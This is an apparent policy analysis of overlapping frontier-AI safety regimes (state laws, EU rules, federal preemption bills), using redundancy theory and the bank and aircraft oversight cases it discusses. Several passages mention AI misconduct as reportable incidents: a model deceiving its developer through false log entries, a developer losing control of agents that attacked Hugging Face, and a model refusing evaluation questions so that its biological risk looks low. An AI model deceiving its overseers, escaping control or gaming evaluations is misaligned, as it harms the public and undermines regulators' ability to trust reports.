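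Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, points out that earlier work took each agency's behaviour as fixed, which left out both free-riding and competition. His model lets agencies choose their own effort, so it can address how far they would relax. A simpler model with the same feature is the volunteer's dilemma, in which each person wants somebody to act but would prefer that somebody else did.

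Suppose *n* agencies learn of a danger. Each gets a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts, and acting costs an agency *c*, such as months of staff time and a court case. The cost is smaller than the benefit, so an agency on its own would always act.

Let *q* be the chance that any one agency waits. An agency that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. An agency that waits gets *b* unless all the others wait too, so on average it gets *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). If acting paid more, every agency would act, and if waiting paid more, every agency would wait. The agencies settle where the two are equal:

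*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), so *q*^(*n*−1) = *c* ÷ *b*

The chance that all *n* agencies wait is *q*^*n*, which is (*c* ÷ *b*)^(*n* ÷ (*n* − 1)). With a cost of 0.3 times the benefit, the results are:

| Number of agencies | Chance that a given agency acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 0% |
| Two | 70% | 9% |
| Three | 45% | 16% |
| Five | 26% | 22% |

As the number of agencies grows, the chance that no agency acts approaches 30%. Each new agency makes the others so much less likely to act that the public is worse protected.

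This result depends on strong assumptions. The agencies have the same costs and benefits, decide at the same time without talking to one another, and care only about whether somebody deals with the danger. The result also assumes that action by one agency is enough. If the agencies can talk, they can agree that one of them will always act first, and the problem disappears as long as that agency does its job.

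A clear legal duty also removes the effect if an agency loses more by breaking it than by acting. Rivalry between agencies can reduce or remove it too. Suppose an agency that acts gets public credit worth 0.2 times the benefit, which reduces its net cost from 0.3 to 0.1. The chance that nobody acts then falls to 1% with two agencies, 3% with three and 6% with five. If the credit is worth more than the cost, every agency acts, and with five agencies the developer faces five investigations of the same event.

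### When people feel protected

Extra safeguards can also change the behaviour of the people they protect. NASA engineers knew that the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters were unreliable, but each seal had a backup, and no failure had ever got through both. Downer suggests that confidence in the backups contributed to the decision to launch Challenger in 1986, when the seals failed and the shuttle broke apart.

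A developer might take more risks because several regulators are watching. Suppose it causes 100 dangerous failures. One regulator would miss 20 of them, and two independent regulators would miss four. The developer would have to cause 500 failures before the second regulator stopped making people safer. But if half of the regulators' misses share a cause, the pair would miss 11 in every 100, and an increase to 180 failures would cancel the benefit.

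A fivefold increase seems unlikely, but an 80% increase is easier to imagine in a fast-growing industry. The developer's managers would also have to know how much protection the regulators provide. If they believe it is 96% when it is 89%, they may take risks that would be reasonable only with truly independent oversight.

### When an extra safeguard brings its own danger

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complicated systems fail in ways nobody foresees because small faults in different parts combine. Backups add parts, so they can also add faults. On this view, even a backup that works perfectly can make the system harder to understand.

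Downer gives the example of a deliberately terrible aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8%. With four, a total loss of power almost never happens, but twice as many engines could explode, so the chance of disaster rises to about 3.9%.

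Each new regulator also adds a place where someone could steal a developer's secrets. If five offices each had a 2% chance a year of losing confidential papers about Developer C's security, the chance that at least one would lose them in a given year would be almost 10%. This risk is a reason to ask whether the fifth office needs the full version, though not to keep the papers from every regulator.

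Regulators can also confuse one another. Officials with two different accounts of an AI incident must work out which is correct, just as the crew of a twin-engine plane must work out which engine has failed. In 1989, the pilot of a British Midland jet shut down the wrong engine. During an AI incident, one regulator might ask the operator to switch off a model at once, while another asks the operator to keep it running so that investigators can study it.

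*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three objections by simulating a simple security system as guards joined it. Common-cause errors could make the system less secure as it grew. Shirking wasted effort and made those errors worse. Riskier behaviour didn't make the system backfire. This ranking fits the arithmetic above, in which shared blind spots also mean that less shirking or risk-taking is enough to cancel the benefit. But these results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and it modelled guards rather than regulators.

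Adding guards could bring a substantial benefit despite Sagan's objections, according to Bunn's *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*. Bunn accepts those objections and adds others, including that guards in a larger force may feel less valued, but he concludes that they show only the need to think carefully about numbers. Adding regulators could likewise help but needs the same careful thought, so the useful evidence comes from industries where regulators have overlapped for a long time.

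### Two examiners for one bank

Many American banks answer to both a state regulator and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law, the Riegle Act, encouraged the two to alternate examinations so that a bank wouldn't face both in the same year. The examiner changes every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses the turns that state and federal examiners take as a natural experiment. Banks can normally choose a charter partly for the regulator that comes with it, so a gap between state and federal grades might only reflect differences between the banks that chose each regulator. Because a fixed schedule decides whose turn it is, a federal examiner is no more likely than a state examiner to arrive when a bank is in trouble. The researchers could therefore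 compare the grades that both gave to the same bank under the same rules.

Examiners grade each bank from 1, the best, to 5. In 45,102 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners gave grades averaging 0.095 points worse than state examiners did. This difference was about a third of the usual variation in a single bank's grade. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and state examiners made 55% of the upgrades.

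Agarwal and colleagues found it unlikely that the regulators were sensibly dividing the work, with quick state checks alternating with full federal examinations. State examiners tended to undo federal downgrades, and a quick check wouldn't normally reverse the findings of a full examination. State examiners were also most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when a bank most needs a thorough examination. When local unemployment rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, the gap between state and federal grades widened by about half.

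The researchers attribute the leniency to concern for the local economy and to a lack of trained, experienced staff. They found no sign that examiners were corrupt or going easy on banks in the hope of future jobs.

The leniency seems to matter, since a bank was about 40% more likely to get into severe distress later if the gap between its past federal and state grades was one standard deviation wider. Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that this proves cause and effect. Some banks may be both hard to judge and likely to fail, although the result remained when the researchers allowed for how much the regulators disagreed in either direction.

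They also studied banks that state and federal regulators had overseen at the same time before they began taking turns. After the change, these banks' grades improved by about 0.08 points relative to similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. The researchers interpret this as softer supervision because they assume the stricter regulator's view had prevailed while both were present.

This is limited evidence against overlap. Taking turns halved the number of examinations that the strict regulator led, so the study mainly shows the effect of replacing a strict check with a lenient one, not of adding a lenient check to a strict one. If anything, the older arrangement, with two regulators at once, was tougher than rotation. The AI laws are closer to that older arrangement, because a report to California doesn't replace a report to New York.

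Regulators overseeing the same firm at the same time can still hinder each other. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, failed in 2008 while two federal agencies, the FDIC and the Office of Thrift Supervision, were overseeing it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that blamed the failure largely on delayed action, which it traced to inconsistent oversight by the two agencies.

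### Several authorities, one aircraft

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killed 346 people. Investigators focused on an automatic flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, and authorities abroad had accepted it.

An authority that approves a foreign aircraft usually validates the certification done by the authority in the manufacturer's home country instead of repeating all of it. In Canada, officials can begin by reviewing the documents behind the foreign certificate, according to a House of Commons committee report. This saves a lot of work, and it is safe as long as the original authority understood the aircraft.

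After the 737 Max crashes, the FAA set up a panel with NASA and nine foreign authorities (JATR, 2019). The panel examined the European and Canadian authorities' reviews as well as the FAA's own (Bellamy, 2019). It found that the FAA knew too little about how the system worked, and was too little involved, to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying it (AINonline, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) adds that Boeing hadn't adequately briefed regulators about the system. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes the company as "effectively auditing its own design".

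It is reasonable to infer that the regulators' failures had a common cause. If Boeing left something important out of its account, the FAA could miss it, and so could a foreign authority that relied on the FAA's work. It is harder to establish how much each foreign authority relied on the FAA for this system, and some may have made separate mistakes.

Afterwards, Transport Canada (2020) carried out its own review alongside the FAA's between October 2019 and August 2020, including test flights. It planned its own order on design changes and training requirements for Canadian crews. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes the agency's extended design review and its conditions for the plane's return. These foreign authorities had existed all along, but now that they were collecting evidence themselves, they were less likely to repeat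 a mistake by the FAA.

Boeing's earlier 747-400 is a counterexample. When Boeing sought approval for it, American and European regulators had an identically worded rule about keeping backup wiring separate. Downer reports that the Europeans read the rule more strictly and made Boeing redesign the wiring late in the process. Boeing ended up with two versions of the aircraft. Two regulators with the same text can therefore disagree, and the stricter reading may catch something the other would have allowed, although the manufacturer pays for it.

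### Which of these conditions hold for advanced AI?

New York's and Illinois's duties do not begin until January 2027, so nobody can yet observe how their offices work alongside California's. The conclusions below are inferences from the wording of the laws and from experience regulating banks and aircraft.

| Overlap | Weakness that both share | What the addition could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three states | The same incident definition and the developer's own documents | A reportable event that the other office misreads or ignores |
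| A state and the EU's AI Office | Mostly the developer's own documents | An event outside the state definition, such as a theft of model weights that injures nobody |
| A state and Britain's AISI | Neither may know about a secret internal model | A dangerous ability that the developer's tests missed |
| A state office and the Illinois auditor | The framework that the developer wrote | A promised test that the developer never ran |

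Because the states share an incident definition, each additional state may add little protection. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 of every 100 dangerous events fall outside that definition and that each state catches 80% of the rest. California alone would catch 48, and adding New York and Illinois would raise the total to about 60. If California's only partner were instead a regulator that used a different definition and independently caught half of all dangerous events, the two would catch 74. That regulator would add 26 events to California's total, compared with about 12 for New York and Illinois combined.

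The copies still have some value. California's emergency office decided that the July attack on Hugging Face wasn't reportable. After a similar attack, New York's office might read the same words differently, as the Europeans did with the wiring rule. New York's office will also have the support of a financial regulator's staff, who may ask questions that emergency planners wouldn't.

Relying on the developer's own evidence is a more serious weakness because it affects Europe as well. If C records a low biological risk only because its model refused the test questions, California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office may all receive documents based on that result. The four offices can check whether the documents are consistent, but they would all still accept the wrong answer. An aviation authority that relied on the FAA was in a similar position, because the FAA had relied on Boeing.

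A regulator or evaluator who runs a separate test could find the mistake. AISI can't fine anyone, but in this example it would probably add more protection than a fourth state with million-dollar penalties. However, it can test only with C's permission. The outside evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice could also add this protection. Victims and employees can help too, by reporting what happened without relying on the developer's account.

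Regulators with different mandates are less likely to miss the same problems. The AI Office looks at risks to European society, a data-protection authority looks at personal information, and a state attorney general can use consumer law even when no frontier-model rule applies. One regulator may therefore find a clear violation in an event that another considers minor.

The study of banks suggests that it also matters how much a regulator has to lose if a company leaves or shrinks. State bank examiners were most lenient when local jobs were at risk. California probably has more to lose than Illinois or Brussels, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, yet it was the first state to sue OpenAI over its agents' attacks. But that is one case, during a boom, and nobody has seen how California would treat an AI developer in a recession.

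Whether regulators leave work to one another depends on the task. Each state's law names an office that must receive incident reports, so New York can't refuse a report just because California already has a copy. Lawsuits are optional, but attorneys general are elected in all three states, and a case against a famous company brings plenty of attention. Several lawsuits over one event are therefore a greater danger than each attorney general waiting for the others to sue.

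Offices are more likely to shirk when reviewing the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. Three small offices will receive the same document, and reading it closely could take days and require expertise they barely have. An office that finds a worrying passage must then spend more time questioning C or pay for outside advice. Because the summaries are exempt from public-records laws, outsiders can't see which offices followed up, so an office gets little credit for the effort and little blame for leaving it to the others. These are the conditions of the volunteer's dilemma. With three offices and a burden of 0.3 times the benefit, there is a 16% chance that nobody asks C about the passage.

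## Can the regimes be made to fit together without losing protection?

One well-staffed office might read C's quarterly summaries more carefully than three small ones, but no other office would be there to catch its mistakes. All the proposals for fitting the regimes together face this problem, though they differ in how much they would merge, from just the forms to the law itself.

### Letting federal compliance count in the states

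The three state laws already contain "substantial equivalence" clauses, which let developers meet some state requirements by following a federal standard instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains how these clauses work. A state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's rules, or stricter. A developer then files a declaration that it will follow the federal standard. It complies with the matching part of state law as long as it follows that standard, and violating the standard also violates state law.

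The clauses in California and New York cover only reports of critical safety incidents, while those in Illinois also cover the framework and the audit. Even with a perfect federal standard, C would still have to produce transparency reports and quarterly summaries under all three states' laws, and register in New York and Illinois.

The states decide what counts as equivalent, and they could disagree. A draft federal bill of June 2026 gave developers 15 days to report an incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California could easily accept that, since its own deadline is the same. New York and Illinois, which allow 72 hours, would find it hard to call the federal deadline equivalent. C would then report to the federal government instead of California but still report to New York and Illinois, so it would file the same number of reports as before.

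States can designate federal guidance, so they needn't wait for Congress to act. If a federal agency published a voluntary reporting standard, California could designate it and then penalize any company that chose to follow the standard but broke it.

Designating a federal standard under SB 53 could leave California without incident reports, because the law allows the designation even if the standard doesn't send those reports to the state. C would save one filing, but California's office would depend on federal officials to forward the report. The state could avoid this by designating only standards that provide for it to receive a copy.

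SB 53 also covers the withdrawal of a federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services must revoke its designation once the standard no longer qualifies, and the developer then returns to the state's rules. But the developer's duties are unclear between the withdrawal and the revocation. Suppose a federal agency withdraws its reporting rule on 1 March, California revokes the designation on 1 June, and C has an incident on 10 April. C has declared that it will follow a rule that no longer exists. Its lawyers might argue that it owes nobody a report, although a court could well find that C can't comply with state law by meeting a standard that no longer exists. A sentence restoring the state duty on the day of withdrawal would remove the doubt.

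The clauses can reduce duplication, but they can't close a gap by themselves, because they only replace duties that the state already imposes. Morrison Foerster argues that they also make a judge less likely to find that a future federal law has implicitly displaced the state laws.

### One form and one place to send it

A common form would not change any law's definitions. C would enter the date, the model, a description of the event and what it has done so far, then add a page for anything specific to one regime, such as the Code of Practice's account of the chain of events. A shared portal could send the form to each office that needs it. C would correct the form once and every office would see the correction, so New York would no longer be left with an outdated account.

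Cyber incident reporting in the United States shows how many requirements there can be to merge. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies, and seven more that agencies had proposed. The department recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, model deadlines and a model form, and suggested studying a single portal.

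Congress had already passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) to bring order to incident reporting. It requires companies in critical sectors to report major incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. A company can skip the report if it gives another federal agency substantially similar information in a similar time, but this exception applies only if CISA and that agency have signed an agreement to share reports.

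CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026. A portal for frontier AI could be even harder to set up, because it would need three states and the European Commission to agree, whereas CISA's delay arose while one government was trying to coordinate its own agencies. A law meant to unify reporting could also add another reporting duty, as CIRCIA would for any company whose usual regulator hasn't signed an agreement with CISA.

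The European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital law. A company would submit one report to a system run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would pass the information to the authorities responsible under NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws. If C's model broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could use the system to notify both its cybersecurity and its data-protection authority. The proposal didn't cover the AI Act, so C would still report separately to the AI Office.

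A portal should forward reports automatically. If its staff decide which reports deserve attention, their mistakes affect every office. In the earlier example, three offices together catch 90% of dangerous failures when half of their misses have a common cause. If portal staff mistakenly withhold 15% of the reports, the three offices catch only about 77% (0.85 × 90%), less than the 80% a single office would catch if it received every report.

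A shared portal would also put every developer's incident reports in one place, where one break-in could expose them all. The portal could delete each report once the offices have downloaded it, but an intruder who already had access would still see new reports.

### Accepting another regulator's audit or report

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts a document or inspection made for another. The EU and the United States set a useful precedent in 2017, when they agreed to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. The US Food and Drug Administration first assessed each EU country's inspectors, which took until July 2019, and both sides kept the right to inspect a factory themselves.

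AI regulators could most easily accept reports written for another regime where both regimes already require the same things. CSIS found four measures in all nine of the sets of rules it compared: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The details differ, and CSIS concludes that the EU rules cover more models, risks and harms than any state law. States could therefore rely on EU reports more than the EU could rely on state reports. An EU model report could supply most of what a state wants to know about biological risk, but a state transparency report couldn't give the AI Office the information it needs about harmful manipulation.

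The equivalence clauses don't allow this at present, because they recognise only federal standards. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to accept the EU's Code as well, but SB 53 doesn't. A state also can't make an agreement with the EU on its own, because the US Constitution requires Congress's consent for state agreements with foreign powers. But a state legislature could amend its law to accept certain European documents, and the AI Office could take an Illinois audit into account when it reviews a company.

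C would then write one technical annex containing its test results and methods, and attach it everywhere. C would still have to publish a version for the states, because the AI Office keeps its copy confidential.

Accepting a document is much safer than accepting its conclusion. If Illinois treated the AI Office's approval of C's risk assessment as final, it would be in the same position as the aviation authorities that relied on American certification of the 737 MAX. Illinois could instead accept the European report and let its own auditor question it.

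Recognition would also remove protection if a state accepted one kind of check in place of another. The Illinois auditor examines whether the company kept its promises, while the Code's outside evaluators examine the model. If each regime accepted the other's check, C could choose the easier one and skip the other. It makes more sense to recognise an audit of the same kind. If New York later copied the Illinois audit rule, for example, one auditor's report could serve both states.

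### Attempts to override the states

Under federal preemption, federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also find that a federal law preempts state law implicitly, for instance when a company can't obey both.

The first big attempt was a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters tried to save by cutting it to five years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. A second attempt, to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, failed that December.

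President Trump then turned to executive action, issuing an order on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. The "sole responsibility" of the Justice Department's new task force was to challenge state AI laws. The department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that described laws like Colorado's as implicitly preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

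The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. Its argument about the order is strong. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but to win they still need a federal statute, a valid regulation or the Constitution to support their case. No court had tested the theory against the frontier laws by the end of November.

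Federal pressure can stop a state AI bill without a ruling. Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House told the state senate's majority leader, a Republican, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

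On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws. The most serious response came in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have stopped states for three years from passing or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would have let states keep laws on how people deploy and use AI.

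*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, and listed other state laws the draft would preempt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish between the two groups. C would have followed a federal version of the three laws, and the states' own versions would have been unenforceable.

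On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

### How the House bill would change the definitions

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The clause might not block those laws, however, because a state could argue that its existing duties aren't "new".

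The bill would keep generally applicable laws in force, so California could still bring a case like its suit against OpenAI, which relies on unfair competition and public nuisance claims.

The federal texts would also change what developers report. The table uses the Future of Privacy Forum's description of the June draft and the Trahan office's summary of the July bill.

| Event | Three state laws | June draft | July bill |
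|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals model weights and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| A developer loses control of a model and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| A model deceives its developer and nobody is hurt | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not reportable as deception | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

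Either federal text would apparently have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. This is the best practical argument for a national law, because one amendment could close a gap that three legislatures copied from one another.

The June draft also shows the danger of preemption. It left out deception, the only event in the table that the state laws can cover. If Congress had passed that draft, C might have had no duty to tell any American regulator about the false log entries in the earlier example. The sponsors put deception back in July, but a drafting mistake in a preemptive law applies in all fifty states, and no state can correct it.

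The July bill would close another gap. Developer B, with $300 million in revenue, is too small for the states' heavier duties. Under the bill, a developer is large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. If B had spent that much, it would have to write a framework and undergo a yearly audit. A licensed outside body would also assess whether safeguards are adequate at developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to do.

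However, the thresholds could only become less protective over time. The bill lets a new official in the Commerce Department raise the 10^26 FLOP threshold by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. At the slower rate of progress assumed earlier, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years later. Developers below the threshold would have no federal duties, and it isn't clear how far a state could regulate them.

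The sponsors tried to keep several enforcers. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue under the federal law for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day breach could cost C $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if the whole month counts as one violation there. Trahan's office said of the June draft that a single standard with multiple enforcers would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

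That protects against a federal attorney general who does nothing, but less against one who brings a weak case. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts any state suit over the same violations on hold while a federal one is pending. The states can resume only if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. C would face fewer lawsuits over one event, but a poor federal case could stop the states from pursuing a good one.

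### The position in December 2026

The bill went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's September record, *US HB9925* (2026), shows no later action. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

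The new version would replace the general ban with "floor preemption". States could keep laws more protective than the federal one, which would override weaker state laws. Trahan's office published an outline on 19 November but not the full text.

It can be hard to tell which law is more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than the July bill's 15 days, but the bill defines an incident more broadly. If a court compared the two laws clause by clause, C might have to report every incident covered by the federal definition within New York's 72 hours. If the court compared them as a whole, it would have to decide whether speed matters more than breadth. The bill could avoid years of litigation by specifying which comparison applies.

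A floor would close gaps in states that have no frontier law, but it wouldn't reduce duplication much. C would gain a federal regulator and might keep all three state ones. The equivalence clauses could help, since the states could accept C's federal incident report in place of a state one.

Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January must start again. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that none of the three panellists at a debate in Washington on 1 December expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. The states may well move first. Lau and colleagues note that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

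### The case for one national standard

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said in the same debate that he wants a "harmonized national approach", not preemption for its own sake. He cited online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. He also argued that inconsistent rules hurt small companies most, and that some might withdraw from a state if compliance became too difficult.

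His example shows a real tension, but the frontier laws don't cause it. Those laws so far don't truly conflict with one another, and they exempt small companies from most duties.

CCIA estimates that preemption would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of very little use for judging what three frontier laws cost.

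Expertise is a better argument for federal preemption. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models, up from $15 million. The larger sum is more than 160 times the $618,000 that California budgeted for its emergency office's work on SB 53. A federal centre with that money could run its own tests, and it could also see classified intelligence that no state office normally would. Supporters also argue against delay. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said in May that preemption becomes harder as states pass more laws that differ (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)).

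### The case for the states, and OpenAI's middle way

Three states have passed frontier AI laws and Congress has passed none, so defenders of state laws argue that a ban on them would have left developers with only voluntary commitments. This argument is strongest against a moratorium, which would have replaced state laws with nothing, and weaker against a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which would impose most of the same duties.

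Their second argument is about the future. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the June draft would turn the present floor "into a federal ceiling". Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The sponsors' answer in the June draft was to let the Commerce Secretary update key definitions by regulation, but that works only if the administration wants to update them. The state lawmakers warned in their letter that technology companies would use the preemption clause to challenge state laws in court that it wasn't meant to cover. That is plausible, because many laws don't separate development from use. For instance, a rule on what a chatbot may tell a child might require the developer to train the model differently.

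At the December debate, Fiefia said that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should deal with matters such as fraud and children's safety. That division would make the frontier laws a federal responsibility, but his own Utah bill suggests that he doesn't want to wait for the federal government to act.

EPIC's Alan Butler proposed a compromise in which Congress would match the strongest state protections nationally and courts would resolve any direct conflict in the ordinary way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* identifies one place where the July bill falls short of that standard. The bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation, although California already protects them.

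OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism". States pass matching laws first, and Congress then builds a national standard on what those laws have in common. Companies get much of the benefit of a single rule without waiting for Congress, which can later work from a text that developers have already had to follow. CSIS similarly argues for treating states as test beds for federal law.

But states that copy one another test only one design. If New York had made every loss of control reportable in 2026 while California required an injury, Congress could later have compared what each office learned and how many useless reports it received. Their identical definitions rule that out. Comparing states is most useful for the parts of their laws that still differ, such as the Illinois audit.

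### Same definitions, or only the same forms?

Regimes that use identical definitions miss the same cases, but different definitions create extra work for the developer. A rough calculation can compare these two drawbacks, using the earlier example in which complying with one regime takes 1,000 hours a year.

The figures in this example are also invented. Suppose that each definition leaves out 20 of every 100 dangerous events. If the definitions are identical, both leave out the same 20. If they differ and their omissions are unrelated, both leave out only four. If half of the omissions are shared and the rest are unrelated, both leave out about 11. Suppose also that C can reuse 90% of its work if the definitions, forms and deadlines are all identical, 80% if only the forms and deadlines are, and 50% if none are.

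| Arrangement for two regimes | C's hours a year | Dangerous events that at least one definition covers |
|---|---|---|
| Same definitions, forms and deadlines | 1,100 | 80 in 100 |
| Different definitions, same forms and deadlines | 1,200 | 89 to 96 in 100 |
| Different definitions, forms and deadlines | 1,500 | 89 to 96 in 100 |

Common forms and deadlines save 300 hours here and lose no coverage. Making the definitions identical as well saves only 100 more hours and leaves 9 to 16 more events in every 100 outside both laws. If different definitions were so much harder to work with that C could reuse only 55% of its work despite the common forms, merging the definitions would save 350 hours, and a legislator might reasonably hesitate over whether to merge them.

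A difference between the laws is worth keeping if someone can name a dangerous event that one definition covers and the other misses. The EU's treatment of stolen weights passes this test because the state laws don't cover a theft that injures nobody. Its inclusion of harmful manipulation also passes. The difference between California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline fails, since both states require reports of the same events. The difference between "discovering" an incident and reasonably believing that one occurred also fails, because it mainly creates room for legal disputes.

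Federal preemption would unify definitions within the United States but would not change the EU's. C would still be subject to two regimes with different gaps. The rules for Developer D, which stays out of the European market, would depend entirely on what Congress wrote.

A legislature could also get some of the benefit of other regimes' definitions, without adopting them, by requiring developers to send the state a copy of any incident report they file with another AI regulator. If someone stole C's weights on Monday and C reported the theft to the AI Office by Saturday, California would receive the same report, even though its own definition doesn't cover the theft. The state wouldn't need a treaty with the EU, because C would send the copy itself.

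Under such a rule, C might word its European reports more cautiously, knowing that three attorneys general would read them, or decide that a doubtful event didn't need reporting. A state could reduce that risk by agreeing not to use its copy of a report as evidence in a penalty case, and it could still investigate the event itself. The rule would also do nothing about a developer that reports to nobody else, as Developer D might.
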